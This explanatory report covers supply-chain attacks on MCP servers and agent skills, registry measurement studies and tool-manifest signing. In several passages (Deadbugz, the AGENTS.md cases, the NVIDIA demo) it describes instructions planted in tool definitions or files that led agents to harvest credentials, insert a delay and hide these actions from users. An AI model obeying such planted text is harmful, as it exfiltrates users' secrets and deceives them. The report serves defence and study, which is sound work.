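The whole attack happened before the agent's first tool call, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports. Asking the user to approve every call would not have stopped it, and a scan of the tool definitions would have missed it. The user could have asked the exchanges whether the servers were theirs. A sandbox might have kept the programs away from the user's wallets and passwords.

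Apiiro found that the hijacker's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February. That is better evidence of harm than a download count. But the same group ran dozens of repositories, so the two MCP servers may account for only a small part of the money.

### Skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Its users can get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. At the start of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Attackers signed up as developers in late January.

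Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace with help from his OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those apparently came from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers chose subjects that people would search for. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities, and another 29 had names easily confused with ClawHub's.

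These skills had professional-looking instructions that required the user to install a helper program first. On Windows the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside. On a Mac the user had to paste in a command, which downloaded a program called Atomic Stealer. It collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware was stored outside the skill's files, so a scan of those files could easily miss it.

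A few skills hid the attack in working code. Two of them, built for the betting site Polymarket, searched its markets as promised, but each search also gave the attacker control of the user's computer. Someone who tried them out would have seen nothing wrong.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them uploaded by one account. Bitdefender estimated that 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These figures come from different dates and samples, and they are counts of skills, not victims. An attacker can quickly upload hundreds of near-identical skills, so a high count may reflect the attackers' effort more than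 their success.

ClawHub responded by having two services scan the skills. Unit 42 still found five malicious ones available between February and May 2026, including one whose author had padded a file with 22 megabytes of filler so that scanners would skip it. ClawHub's operators deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. (Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's security product, so the two companies' reports are not independent of each other.)

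Two of the five contained no conventional malware. A skill called `money-radar` offered advice on overseas financial products to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. On each use, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other, `letssendit`, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to inflate the price of a new token.

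Pinning would not have stopped `money-radar`, because its publisher could change the list without changing the skill. But the skill's instructions openly showed where the list came from and which links to use, so anyone who read them could have rejected the skill. Reading the instructions would also have helped with most of the ClawHavoc skills, if the reader was suspicious of a program from an unknown website.

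### A server that waits for the third call

On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests in 74 minutes. A pull request proposes a change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Pillar Security discovered the campaign and describes it in *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026). Seventeen of the requests would have added a remote MCP server called `productivity-suite` to a project's configuration, so that developers who used the project might connect their agents to it. Four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's own computer, and two tried to get the server listed in directories.

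The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. Both worked normally while the server counted each client's calls. After the third call, the server changed its responses to requests for its tools or prompts. The new text instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to conceal this from the user. This was delayed tool poisoning, so a reviewer who connected, read the definitions and made one test call would have seen nothing harmful.

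When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open and GitHub showed none as merged. He names no victims. Deadbugz was a real attempted attack, but there is no evidence that it succeeded.

Fogel advises hosts to record a fingerprint of each tool definition when the user approves it, and to ask for approval again if the definition changes. That would have caught Deadbugz the next time the host fetched the tool list. A reviewer could also have found the trigger in the server's source code, which the attacker had published on GitHub. But a remote server doesn't have to run the published code, and a more careful attacker would have published a version without the trigger.

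### Companies that host servers

Smithery is a registry that also builds and hosts MCP servers from GitHub repositories that their authors submit. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian noticed that authors could specify which folder the build system should use, and that the system didn't check whether the folder was in the author's repository.

The researchers specified the folder one level up, which was the build system's home folder. It contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud service on which the servers ran. Smithery needed this credential to store packages, but it also allowed its holder to run commands on the machines. The account contained 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. The researchers recorded the traffic to one server and found that a client had sent a key for an online service with its request.

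GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October, writing that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers". The flaw left the servers open to attack, but GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

If an attacker had found the flaw first, users' checks would probably not have helped, because the server's address, publisher and tool definitions could all have stayed the same while a different program ran behind them. Smithery could have prevented the problem by restricting either the folder or the credential. Users could only have limited their losses, by giving servers credentials that expire quickly and permit little. GitGuardian found that most servers used long-lived keys instead.

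Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, had an MCP server that let customers manage their hosting accounts through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in this server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need their passwords. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects.

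That figure comes from Mittwald's own incident report. It is more credible than one derived from downloads, because an attacked company can count from its own records and has little reason to exaggerate. Mittwald also believes that the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of events in its logs.

The customers had connected to the genuine server of a company they already used, so they would have found nothing wrong by vetting the publisher. David recommends measures for the operator, such as tokens with narrow permissions and a security review before launch.

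### Files that configure the agent

Coding agents look for instructions in the folder where they start. Several of them, including OpenAI's Codex, read a plain-text file called AGENTS.md, in which a developer might explain how to test the project. Anyone who can put a file with that name in that folder can therefore give the agent instructions.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file, disguised as engineering notes, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Forever's software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious, and Forever traced the instruction to install it to this file. The file also led the agent to rewrite its own configuration. Codex starts the MCP servers listed in that configuration, so a text file in the wrong folder can give the agent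 a tool that its user never chose.

The observed attack consists of one file on one customer's computer, which Forever blocked before any malicious code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. In demonstrations, Forever showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and it reproduced the attack on both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, but elsewhere in the same article, half is the share of companies whose employees use such agents at all, which is a much less alarming claim. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers.

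A list of known malicious packages was enough to stop this attack, but it would not have included a new malicious package. Starting agents only in project folders would have prevented this agent from reaching the file. A host could also require the user's approval before an agent changes its own configuration.

Researchers had already demonstrated similar attacks. Check Point Research found that Codex would start MCP servers listed in a project's own files without asking the user. A developer who copied a malicious project and ran Codex in it would have run the attacker's commands. Codex trusted entries based on their location without checking their contents, so an attacker could also replace a harmless entry with a malicious one later. Techzine reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0. In another demonstration, NVIDIA built a software library that wrote an AGENTS.md file whenever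 it detected Codex. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the delay out of its summaries.

Attackers can also tamper with the host, and a host's checks on its tools are of little use once an attacker controls it. In October 2026 Cursor's marketplace delivered a malicious version of the Claude Code extension. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension added a login key to the user's machine and sent out details about it, until version 2.1.314 replaced the malicious version. Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that it also tried to open a hidden connection for remote access.

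### Who should make it safe to start a local server?

A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can alter the configuration can make the host run a program of their choice. In April 2026, OX Security reported this as a weakness in MCP's software development kits, which run the command they receive. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is intended.

*When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (remote code execution, or running one's own code on someone else's machine) is practiceoverflow's critical account of the dispute. According to this account, Anthropic's reasons are that this way of starting servers is meant for trusted local development and that the host application is responsible if someone tampers with the configuration.

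Anthropic's argument has some merit, because the kit receives a command without information about whether the user typed it or a malicious website supplied it, whereas the host may well have that information. Allowing only familiar programs to start wouldn't help much either, because the rule would have to allow `npx`, which can fetch and run a malicious package as easily as a good one.

The case for changing the kits is that the developers of so many hosts have made this mistake. practiceoverflow counts more than 30 disclosures in five months, at least ten of them rated high or critical. One concerned the code editor Windsurf. A user only had to open a malicious page, and the editor would register a new MCP server and run the attacker's commands. Windsurf's developers fixed their product, but the kits have not changed, so developers of other hosts can still make the same mistake.

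Hosts will need fixing either way, because the kit can't determine where a command came from. But the kit could block a program from starting until the host confirms that the user has approved that exact command. A careless developer could still write code that always confirms, but would at least have to notice that approval is required.

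## How common are weaknesses and unannounced changes in public servers?

The best evidence on how many public MCP servers have problems is *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official MCP Registry by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University. It suggests that about 7.6% of the servers with available source code have a serious weakness. The entries for about a fifth of all servers in the registry had changed at least once. Kraishan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions.

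Other researchers have published rates of anything from 1.2% to 91.8%. Most of the difference comes from what they counted and where they looked.

### What Kraishan counted

In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the whole registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Publishers add a record for each new version of an entry. Each record contains a short description, the packages that hold the server and the addresses of any remote copies, but no tool definitions.

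Of these servers, 17,190 named a GitHub repository that Kraishan could look up. In 2,548 cases the repository no longer existed, and nearly 300 more yielded no usable code. That left 14,353 servers, two thirds of the registry. Kraishan excluded the rest from the calculations rather than count them as safe, so the rates do not cover servers with closed source code.

A scanner then searched the code for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. Some patterns match lines that turn off authentication. Each match is a finding, and the scanner produced 4,719 findings in 2,183 servers. A finding is only a reason for suspicion, because the scanner doesn't run the server and can't show whether an attacker could reach the code.

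Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand to measure how often the scanner was right. Of these, 294 were findings, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any, and Kraishan judged 165 of them (56%) to be real. The other 120 items were files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of those files contained a real problem.

The most common class was unauthenticated network exposure, meaning code that leaves a server open to other machines or websites without proper checks on who is calling. The scanner found it in 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan confirmed 30 of the 42 findings in the sample, so the corrected rate is

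9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%,

or about 980 servers. The same calculation gives very different results for other classes.

| Class of weakness | Servers flagged | Confirmed, out of 42 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
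| Running a caller's text as a command or code | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Passing on a caller's credential | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | none to check | none |

A scanner can easily detect a dependency without a fixed version, because the whole problem is on one line. Detecting command injection requires following a caller's text through the program to see whether it can end up as a command, which this scanner can't do. Its raw rate for command injection was about six times too high.

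Kraishan treats exposure, command injection and passing on credentials as serious. The corrected rates for these three weaknesses add up to about 7.6%, compared with the 11.14% of servers that had at least one serious finding before correction. Kraishan calls the corrected rates lower bounds because the method removes false alarms but doesn't add weaknesses that the scanner missed. That claim is a little too strong, because one person did all the labelling, 42 findings are a small sample, and the paper's own interval for exposure runs from 5.4% to 7.9%.

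A server that accepts connections from any machine is much safer behind a company firewall than on a public address, and the source code doesn't show where it runs. Kraishan blames the defaults in the templates and frameworks that developers start from. If that's right, a few framework maintainers could fix much of the problem by changing those defaults.

### Entries that change under the same name

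Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote addresses at some point. This includes the 40.6% mentioned earlier, whose description or destination changed silently under the same identifiers.

These percentages exclude servers with only one version, since there is no second version to compare. The 4,547 servers behind the 51.1% make up 21% of the whole registry.

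Most of the silent changes are also less serious than the term suggests. Of the roughly 3,600 servers with a silent change, 3,242 had a change to the description in their registry entry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) points out that the registry limits this description to 100 characters. It is separate from the tool description that the model receives. A silent change could be as small as the developer of an invoice reader changing "Reads invoices" to "Reads invoices and receipts".

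Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner, tracked the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, ending in late July 2026. Three quarters of the servers never changed their entry, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed their entry, but only 3.3% changed the description.

On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. Only about 12% changed within a month, because the same few servers change repeatedly. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, the monthly figure would have been 36%.

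Kraishan found that among servers that changed at all, the median time to first change was zero days. The paper concludes that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This doesn't follow, because few people install a server on the day it first appears. The early changes are more likely to be developers correcting mistakes in new entries. Bharti followed one group of servers from their first week to their tenth, and their rate of change fell from 20.2 to 6.9 per 1,000 server-days.

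Registry data can also miss changes that matter more than a new description. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the same tool calls on 16 live servers for 77 days. Seven tools began responding differently, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Some of these differences may reflect new data rather than new code, but in either case a user could not have detected them from version numbers.

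### A move or a takeover?

Of the 8,900 servers with several versions, 370 moved their remote address to a different host but kept their registry name. This is the closest thing to a rug pull visible in registry data.

Suppose the registry entry for an invoice reader points to one hosting company in version 1.0 and another in version 1.1. The developer may have found cheaper hosting, or someone may have stolen the developer's GitHub account and replaced the address with their own. In both cases, the registry receives a valid login from the account that owns the name, followed by a new address. It therefore has no information to give hosts or users about why the address changed or who was using the account.

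Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, which is very plausible, and doesn't claim that any were malicious. Half of the scanned servers had no stars on GitHub, so many are probably small projects whose developers try one hosting service after another. Live servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 live servers in one round of measurements in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Still, Kraishan reports no investigation of the individual moves, so the number of takeovers among them, if any, is unknown.

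The moves may also affect fewer people than Kraishan implies. A host's configuration normally contains the remote server's address, so users who have already installed the server would stay with the old address until something updates it, rather than being redirected as the paper describes. The new address mainly reaches new users, and hosts or catalogues that look up the entry again.

An attacker may also be able to take over a server without changing its address. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, checked the links in four catalogues in the summer of 2025 and found 1,379 dead ones. In 212 cases, the owner had deleted the GitHub account and anyone could register its name again. Another 304 links led to accounts that their owners had renamed. GitHub redirects the old name to the new one until someone else registers the old name and recreates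 the repository. In either case, an attacker could put a server at the address the catalogue already lists. Li and Gao do not report that anyone had done so.

Expired domains create the same opportunity with remote servers. OX Security surveyed 15,465 servers listed in five registries. These servers shared 5,095 hostnames, and OX Security researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan reports in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led to a server. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server.

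This is the most serious result of OX's survey, and it concerns about one hostname in 850. OX sells security products, and its article overstates the importance of some other results. For example, it reports that 15.6% of hostnames lead to machines outside the United States. That may matter to a company with rules about where its data can go, but it isn't a weakness in the server, and a European company might prefer it. Another 0.45%, only about 23 hostnames, used services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet, which is a better reason for concern.

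### Can users spot the weak servers?

Servers with silent changes were more likely to have serious findings. Kraishan calculated an odds ratio of 2.96 from the 6,699 scanned servers with several versions. The odds are the number of servers with a serious finding divided by the number without one. If 10% of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, their odds would be 10 to 90. An odds ratio of 2.96 would then mean that about 25% of the servers with silent changes had one. (The 10% is only an example.)

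This is a correlation, and rewriting a description doesn't create a security hole. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. Project size may also explain some of the correlation, since a large project has more code for the scanner to match and probably publishes more versions. The figure of 2.96 isn't adjusted for either. But anyone can see an entry's history without reading the source code, so a record of silent changes is an easily checked reason to take a closer look.

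The number of GitHub stars is a much weaker signal. Its rank correlation with the number of findings was only 0.008. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings (7.5%), but the second-least popular tenth, not the least popular, had the highest (18.6%).

Stars look more useful after adjusting for the size and age of the code. If a server has 1,000 stars, its odds of a serious finding are then about a fifth of those of an otherwise identical server with no stars. But popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises their odds, so stars are less useful for choosing between servers than the adjusted figure suggests. Recent maintenance and a declared licence didn't help predict serious findings.

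An outdated connection method was a clearer warning sign. Of the 308 servers that still declared the older method, SSE, 44.2% had a serious finding, compared with 12.3% of those that used its replacement. Kraishan attributes the difference to SSE servers having older code that gets less maintenance.

### Where are the poisoned tools?

The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan gives an upper bound of 0.027%, or about four servers. It comes from a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval. With zero cases among *n* servers and 95% confidence, the upper limit is

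1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 14,357 ≈ 0.027%.

The true uncertainty is greater, because the formula accounts for chance but assumes that the scanner recognises every poisoned description. The scanner also checked only the tool definitions it could extract from source code, and it extracted some from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Using 4,238 as *n* raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, which is still low but more than three times the published bound.

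The scanner's patterns for poisoning cover text that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read credential files first, and tags that emphasize such orders. They would probably catch a copy of Invariant Labs' original demonstration, but could easily miss the same request phrased as a routine technical requirement. They would also miss provider misbinding, which needs no suspicious wording. A remote server can also send definitions that don't appear in its public code.

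Kraishan's result is therefore good evidence that crude tool poisoning is very rare in the official registry, but weak evidence about attackers who try to avoid detection.

Li and Gao also searched descriptions for suspicious phrases and emphatic tags, and flagged 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, including one that its developer had deliberately made vulnerable to teach security. Five others had descriptions that instructed the model to call another tool, apparently with good intentions. For example, the description of one tool that lists emails instructs the model to use a second tool to mark them as handled. This becomes risky if another server offers a tool with the same name as the second. Li and Gao found that Cursor then ran whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other.

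*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. The study covers 1,899 servers, but the researchers managed to run the tool-poisoning scanner on only 73, so 5.5% means four servers. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 13%. The detailed results also describe the four cases as "potential" tool poisoning. They are too few and too uncertain to contradict Kraishan.

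### Why the published rates differ

| Study | What the researchers examined | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of open-source servers, mid-2025 | 7.2% with a general vulnerability |
| Li and Gao | Code of servers in four catalogues, mid-2025 | 1.2% to 4.4% vulnerable, depending on the catalogue |
| Kraishan | Code of servers in the official registry, August 2026 | 11.1% with a serious finding, about 7.6% after correction |
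| Padilla | Live servers on the internet, July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth, a standard login method |
| OX Security | Hostnames from five registries, October 2026 | 2.3% no longer leading anywhere |

The 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues is close to Kraishan's 7.6% only by coincidence, because the most common weakness differed between the two studies. Half of the vulnerable servers in the earlier study, by Hasan and colleagues, had exposed credentials, such as a secret key left in the code. Kraishan's corrected figures consist mostly of network exposure, with careless handling of secrets at only 0.26%.

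The 7.2% represents 42 servers, which implies that the researchers scanned only about 583 of the 1,899. Li and Gao similarly collected 67,057 servers from six catalogues but searched only four of the catalogues for vulnerable code, and some entries pointed to the same repository. Dividing their 833 vulnerable servers by 67,057 would therefore understate the rate.

The choice of catalogue also affects the results, because many listed projects are hardly used. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. Removing such projects before scanning will change the measured rate.

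Padilla's 91.8% is much higher than the other figures mainly because it measures something different. Padilla sent requests to 414 servers that were reachable over the internet and recorded whether they used OAuth. Kraishan's population includes many local servers, which may not need a login, and the scanner flags only code that matches certain patterns, so it might miss a server with no login code at all. Padilla's figure also doesn't mean that 91.8% of live servers are vulnerable, because some may use a different login method and others, such as a public weather service, may not need one. Padilla's tests of how the servers behaved found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

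Even estimates of where servers are located depend on where researchers look. OX found 15.6% of hostnames outside the United States. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, based on internet scans rather than catalogues, places 39.7% of 7,697 services inside the country.

Researchers also differ in how thoroughly they check their results. Li and Gao examined 41 of the servers they had flagged and confirmed 37, or 90%, while Kraishan confirmed 56% of findings. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* shows how much checking can reduce a raw count. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in the code of about 19,000 servers, and a second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent running on a different model then checked a random 2,287 of those and accepted 438, or 19%. Human reviewers had not yet examined any of them.

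A scanner that looks for more kinds of problem can report many findings and still be accurate. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 27,123 findings in 10,121 servers, or 2.7 per server, which is eight times the rate from Kraishan's scanner. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the findings in a sandbox and succeeded with 124.

Nearly a third of these findings involve several tools on the same server. For example, one tool may run commands but block any that contain an instruction to delete files, while another writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to save the blocked instruction in a script, then use the first to run the script. A scanner that examines each tool separately would miss this weakness.

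Zha and colleagues warn that their totals do not measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are. One server can account for many findings, and they checked findings from only 100 servers. Their method also assumes the attacker can already call the server's tools, so a finding may be much less urgent on a server that only its owner can use.

These rates go out of date quickly. If the November count in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* is comparable with Kraishan's, the official registry tripled in three months, and about two thirds of its servers have appeared since the census.

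## How is a tool manifest signed and checked?

A host can detect that a tool has changed only if it has something reliable to compare the tool with. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in check of this kind. The host can store each approved definition, or its hash, and make the comparison itself, or the publisher can issue a signed manifest that any host can check.

Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft for an MCP security tool, describes one way to sign and check a tool manifest. The publisher chooses the fields to cover, converts them to a fixed form, adds a label for the type of document, signs the result and publishes it. The host fetches the definition, rebuilds the same bytes, checks the signature and the key, then admits or refuses the tool.

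### Which fields to sign

Suppose the accounts department's server also offers a tool called `delete_invoice`, which it marks as destructive so that the host prompts the user for approval before each call. The publisher signs only the tool's name, description and input schema. If an intruder on the server changes the mark to read-only, the signature still verifies because it doesn't cover the mark, and a host that relies on the mark no longer prompts the user.

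Assay's documents differ on which parts of a tool definition the signature covers. In the specification, it covers everything except the signature itself. In *MCP Tool Signing with Sigstore* (2026), Assay's design note for a planned extension, it covers only the name, description and input schema. gkanellopoulos proposes signing seven fields, adding the title, output schema, annotations and execution settings to those three. That list follows the 2025 version of the protocol and omits icons, so an intruder could still swap a tool's icon for a more familiar one.

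A schema can also refer to a definition stored elsewhere. A signature on that schema covers the reference but not the definition, so gkanellopoulos replaces each reference with the definition before signing.

Some signed manifests contain no tool definitions. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of a program that starts MCP servers for agents, describes a signature over the server's name, version, publisher and package hash. The hash covers any tool descriptions written in the package, but not those the server fetches from elsewhere at runtime. The hash is optional, and without it the signature covers only the name, version and publisher, so it would be valid whatever code the package contained.

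### Putting the JSON in canonical form

A signature covers exact bytes, but JSON allows many ways to write the same data. If a server's new software lists the fields in a different order, the definition means the same and the old signature fails. Both sides therefore convert the definition to a canonical form first. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define the one that Assay, Bernstein and gkanellopoulos all use, also known as RFC 8785. Its main rules are:

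- no spaces or line breaks between elements;
- the fields of every object in a fixed alphabetical order, at every level;
- the items of a list in their original order;
- numbers as JavaScript prints them, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002;
- text in the UTF-8 encoding, with its characters unchanged.

The definition of `read_invoice` then becomes a single line:

```json
{"description":"Read a PDF invoice and return the supplier, due date and total.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"path":{"description":"Location of the PDF file","type":"string"}},"required":["path"],"type":"object"},"name":"read_invoice"}
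```

JCS forbids two fields with the same name in one object. If a definition had two descriptions, one program might keep the first and another the last. The verifier could then approve a harmless description while the host gave the model the other one.

Keeping lists in order causes some false alarms. A server that returns its required arguments in a new order fails its signature check, even though the requirements are the same. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) avoids this by sorting lists too. That works for its manifests, whose lists hold things like host names, but it would be a mistake for tool schemas, where a list can state that the first item must be a date and the second an amount.

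The rule about unchanged characters closes a small gap in signature checking. Unicode can represent an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent. FINOS's *tool release metadata* describes a canonical form that converts both to the same spelling, so someone can serve text that differs from the signed text without invalidating the signature. This would rarely matter in a description, but two file names that look identical might refer to different files.

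Canonical forms have caused worse problems than that. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) gives an example from an XML-based login system. A signed message contained the address `barney@latacora.com<!---->.evil.com`, with an empty comment in the middle. The canonical form dropped the comment, so the signature covered an address at `evil.com`, but the program that read the message took only the text before the comment, `barney@latacora.com`.

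Latacora's alternative is to send the exact bytes that were signed and use nothing else. This suits a manifest that the host downloads as a file. It suits live tool definitions less well, because they arrive inside a larger JSON message that a gateway may have rewritten on the way, so a host that wants to compare the two still needs a canonical form. (It could also discard the live text after the comparison and give the model the text from the verified file.)

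### From canonical form to signature

A publisher may use one key to sign several kinds of document. To stop anyone from passing off one kind as another, the Assay signer puts the document's type in front of the canonical form, together with the length of each part. The lengths show where the type ends and the definition begins. For a definition *T* without its signature field, the publisher computes:

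```text
c = JCS(T)
m = "DSSEv1" + " " + length(type) + " " + type + " " + length(c) + " " + c
d = SHA-256(c)
σ = Sign(private key, m)
```

The signature *σ* covers the string *m*, which is called the pre-authentication encoding. The hash *d* only gives the verifier a quick first check.

`Sign` stands for Ed25519, a signature scheme that Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify in full. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which can be added to one another. The scheme fixes one point *B*, and [*n*]*B* means *B* added to itself *n* times. Computing [*n*]*B* is easy, but working out *n* from the result is infeasible for an ordinary computer. The private key is 32 random bytes. Hashing it yields a secret number *s* and a secret string *p*, and the public key is the point *A* = [*s*]*B*. To sign *m*, the publisher computes:

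```text
r = H(p, m)            R = [r]B
h = H(R, A, m)         S = (r + h·s) mod L
σ = (R, S)
```

*H* is the hash function SHA-512 applied to its inputs joined together, and *L* is a fixed prime for which [*L*]*B* is zero. The verifier knows *A*, *m*, *R* and *S*, computes *h* again and checks that

[8*S*]*B* = [8]*R* + [8*h*]*A*.

This holds for a genuine signature because [*S*]*B* = [*r*]*B* + [*h*·*s*]*B* = *R* + [*h*]*A*. Multiplying both sides by 8 deals with a technical property of the curve. If anyone changes a word of the description, *h* changes and the two sides no longer match. Making them match again would require a new *S*, which can't be computed without *s*. The signature is 64 bytes long, however large the definition. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the scheme.

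### The smallest example

The smallest possible JSON object is `{}`. It isn't a usable tool definition, but it is easy to follow through the procedure. It is already in canonical form and takes up two bytes. The type in the Assay draft is 35 bytes long, so the pre-authentication string, which the draft prints in full, is:

```text
DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.assay.tool+json;v=1 2 {}
```

The publisher signs these 50 bytes. The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, which maintains standards for packaging software, happens to use `{}` as a placeholder and publishes its SHA-256 hash:

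```text
44136fa355b3678a1146ad16f7e8649e94fb4fc21fe77e8310c060f61caaff8a
```

This is the value of *d*. If a server sends `{ }` with a space inside, the canonical form removes the space and the signature still matches. If it sends `{"a":1}`, the string ends in `7 {"a":1}` and the signature check fails.

A later example in the draft wrongly gives the length of the same type as 38. A program that copied this value would produce signatures that correct verifiers reject. Implementers of such a scheme should test it against values computed by someone else.

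### Checking a definition

The verifier reverses the procedure. Given a received definition *T′*, a claimed hash *d*, a signature *σ* and a public key, it computes *c′* and *m′* from *T′* and accepts only if

SHA-256(*c′*) = *d*, Verify(public key, *m′*, *σ*) holds, and the key is on the list of trusted keys.

If an intruder on the invoice server changes "total" to "full text" in the description of `read_invoice`, the result of Assay's check depends on what else the intruder does. Assay reports the result as an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes.

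| What else the intruder does | What the verifier finds | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The hash does not match | 4 (invalid) |
| Recomputes the hash | The signature does not match | 4 (invalid) |
| Signs the new text with another key | The signature is valid but the key is not trusted | 3 (untrusted) |
| Deletes the signature | Nothing to check | 2 (unsigned) if the policy requires signatures, otherwise 0 (success) |

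The attack in the last row is the easiest. If a host accepts unsigned tools, anyone who can edit a tool's definition can also remove its signature without the host detecting the change. Hosts will need to accept unsigned tools until most publishers sign theirs, but they could at least record which tools used to be signed and reject those tools if the signature is missing.

A small change to a tool's definition shows up in its hash as clearly as a large one. In gkanellopoulos's demonstration, the hash of the original definition starts with `e6a93f2d`. Subtly rewording the definition changes the start to `8917d790`, and removing a read-only mark changes it to `5d86cbd8`.

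Publishers can put the signature in various places. Assay's scheme includes it in the tool definition, so the server sends both together. Bernstein uses a separate file beside the manifest, and Metere's hosts fetch a small signed document from a fixed address on the server. An attacker who controls any of these places still can't produce a valid signature for new text, though they can withhold the document or serve an old one.

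When the manifest is separate, the host must verify it and also request the live definitions, select the same fields, put them in canonical form and compare the hashes. It should do this each time it fetches the tool list and before any of the text reaches the model, because some servers, such as the one in the Deadbugz campaign, change their definitions only after a few calls. Comparing tool by tool makes sense because a server may show different tools to users with different permissions. A live tool that isn't in the manifest counts as unsigned.

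gkanellopoulos's software has a quick offline mode that makes only this comparison and skips the signature. That is fine if the host verified the manifest earlier and has kept it safe. If the manifest has just arrived from the same server as the definitions, an intruder could have replaced both.

Finally, the host has to act on the result. Bernstein can refuse to start a server that fails the check, or it can log a warning and start it anyway. New installations refuse by default, while existing ones begin with warnings so that an upgrade doesn't disable every server at once. Metere's software also has a version that only warns. Warning-only modes help an administrator find which tools would fail, but they don't stop an attack.

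### Which key to trust

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some private key signed the definition. An Assay publisher can include the public key next to the signature, but so can an attacker, so the draft forbids verifiers from trusting a key just because it is included. The host has to learn from another source which key belongs to the publisher.

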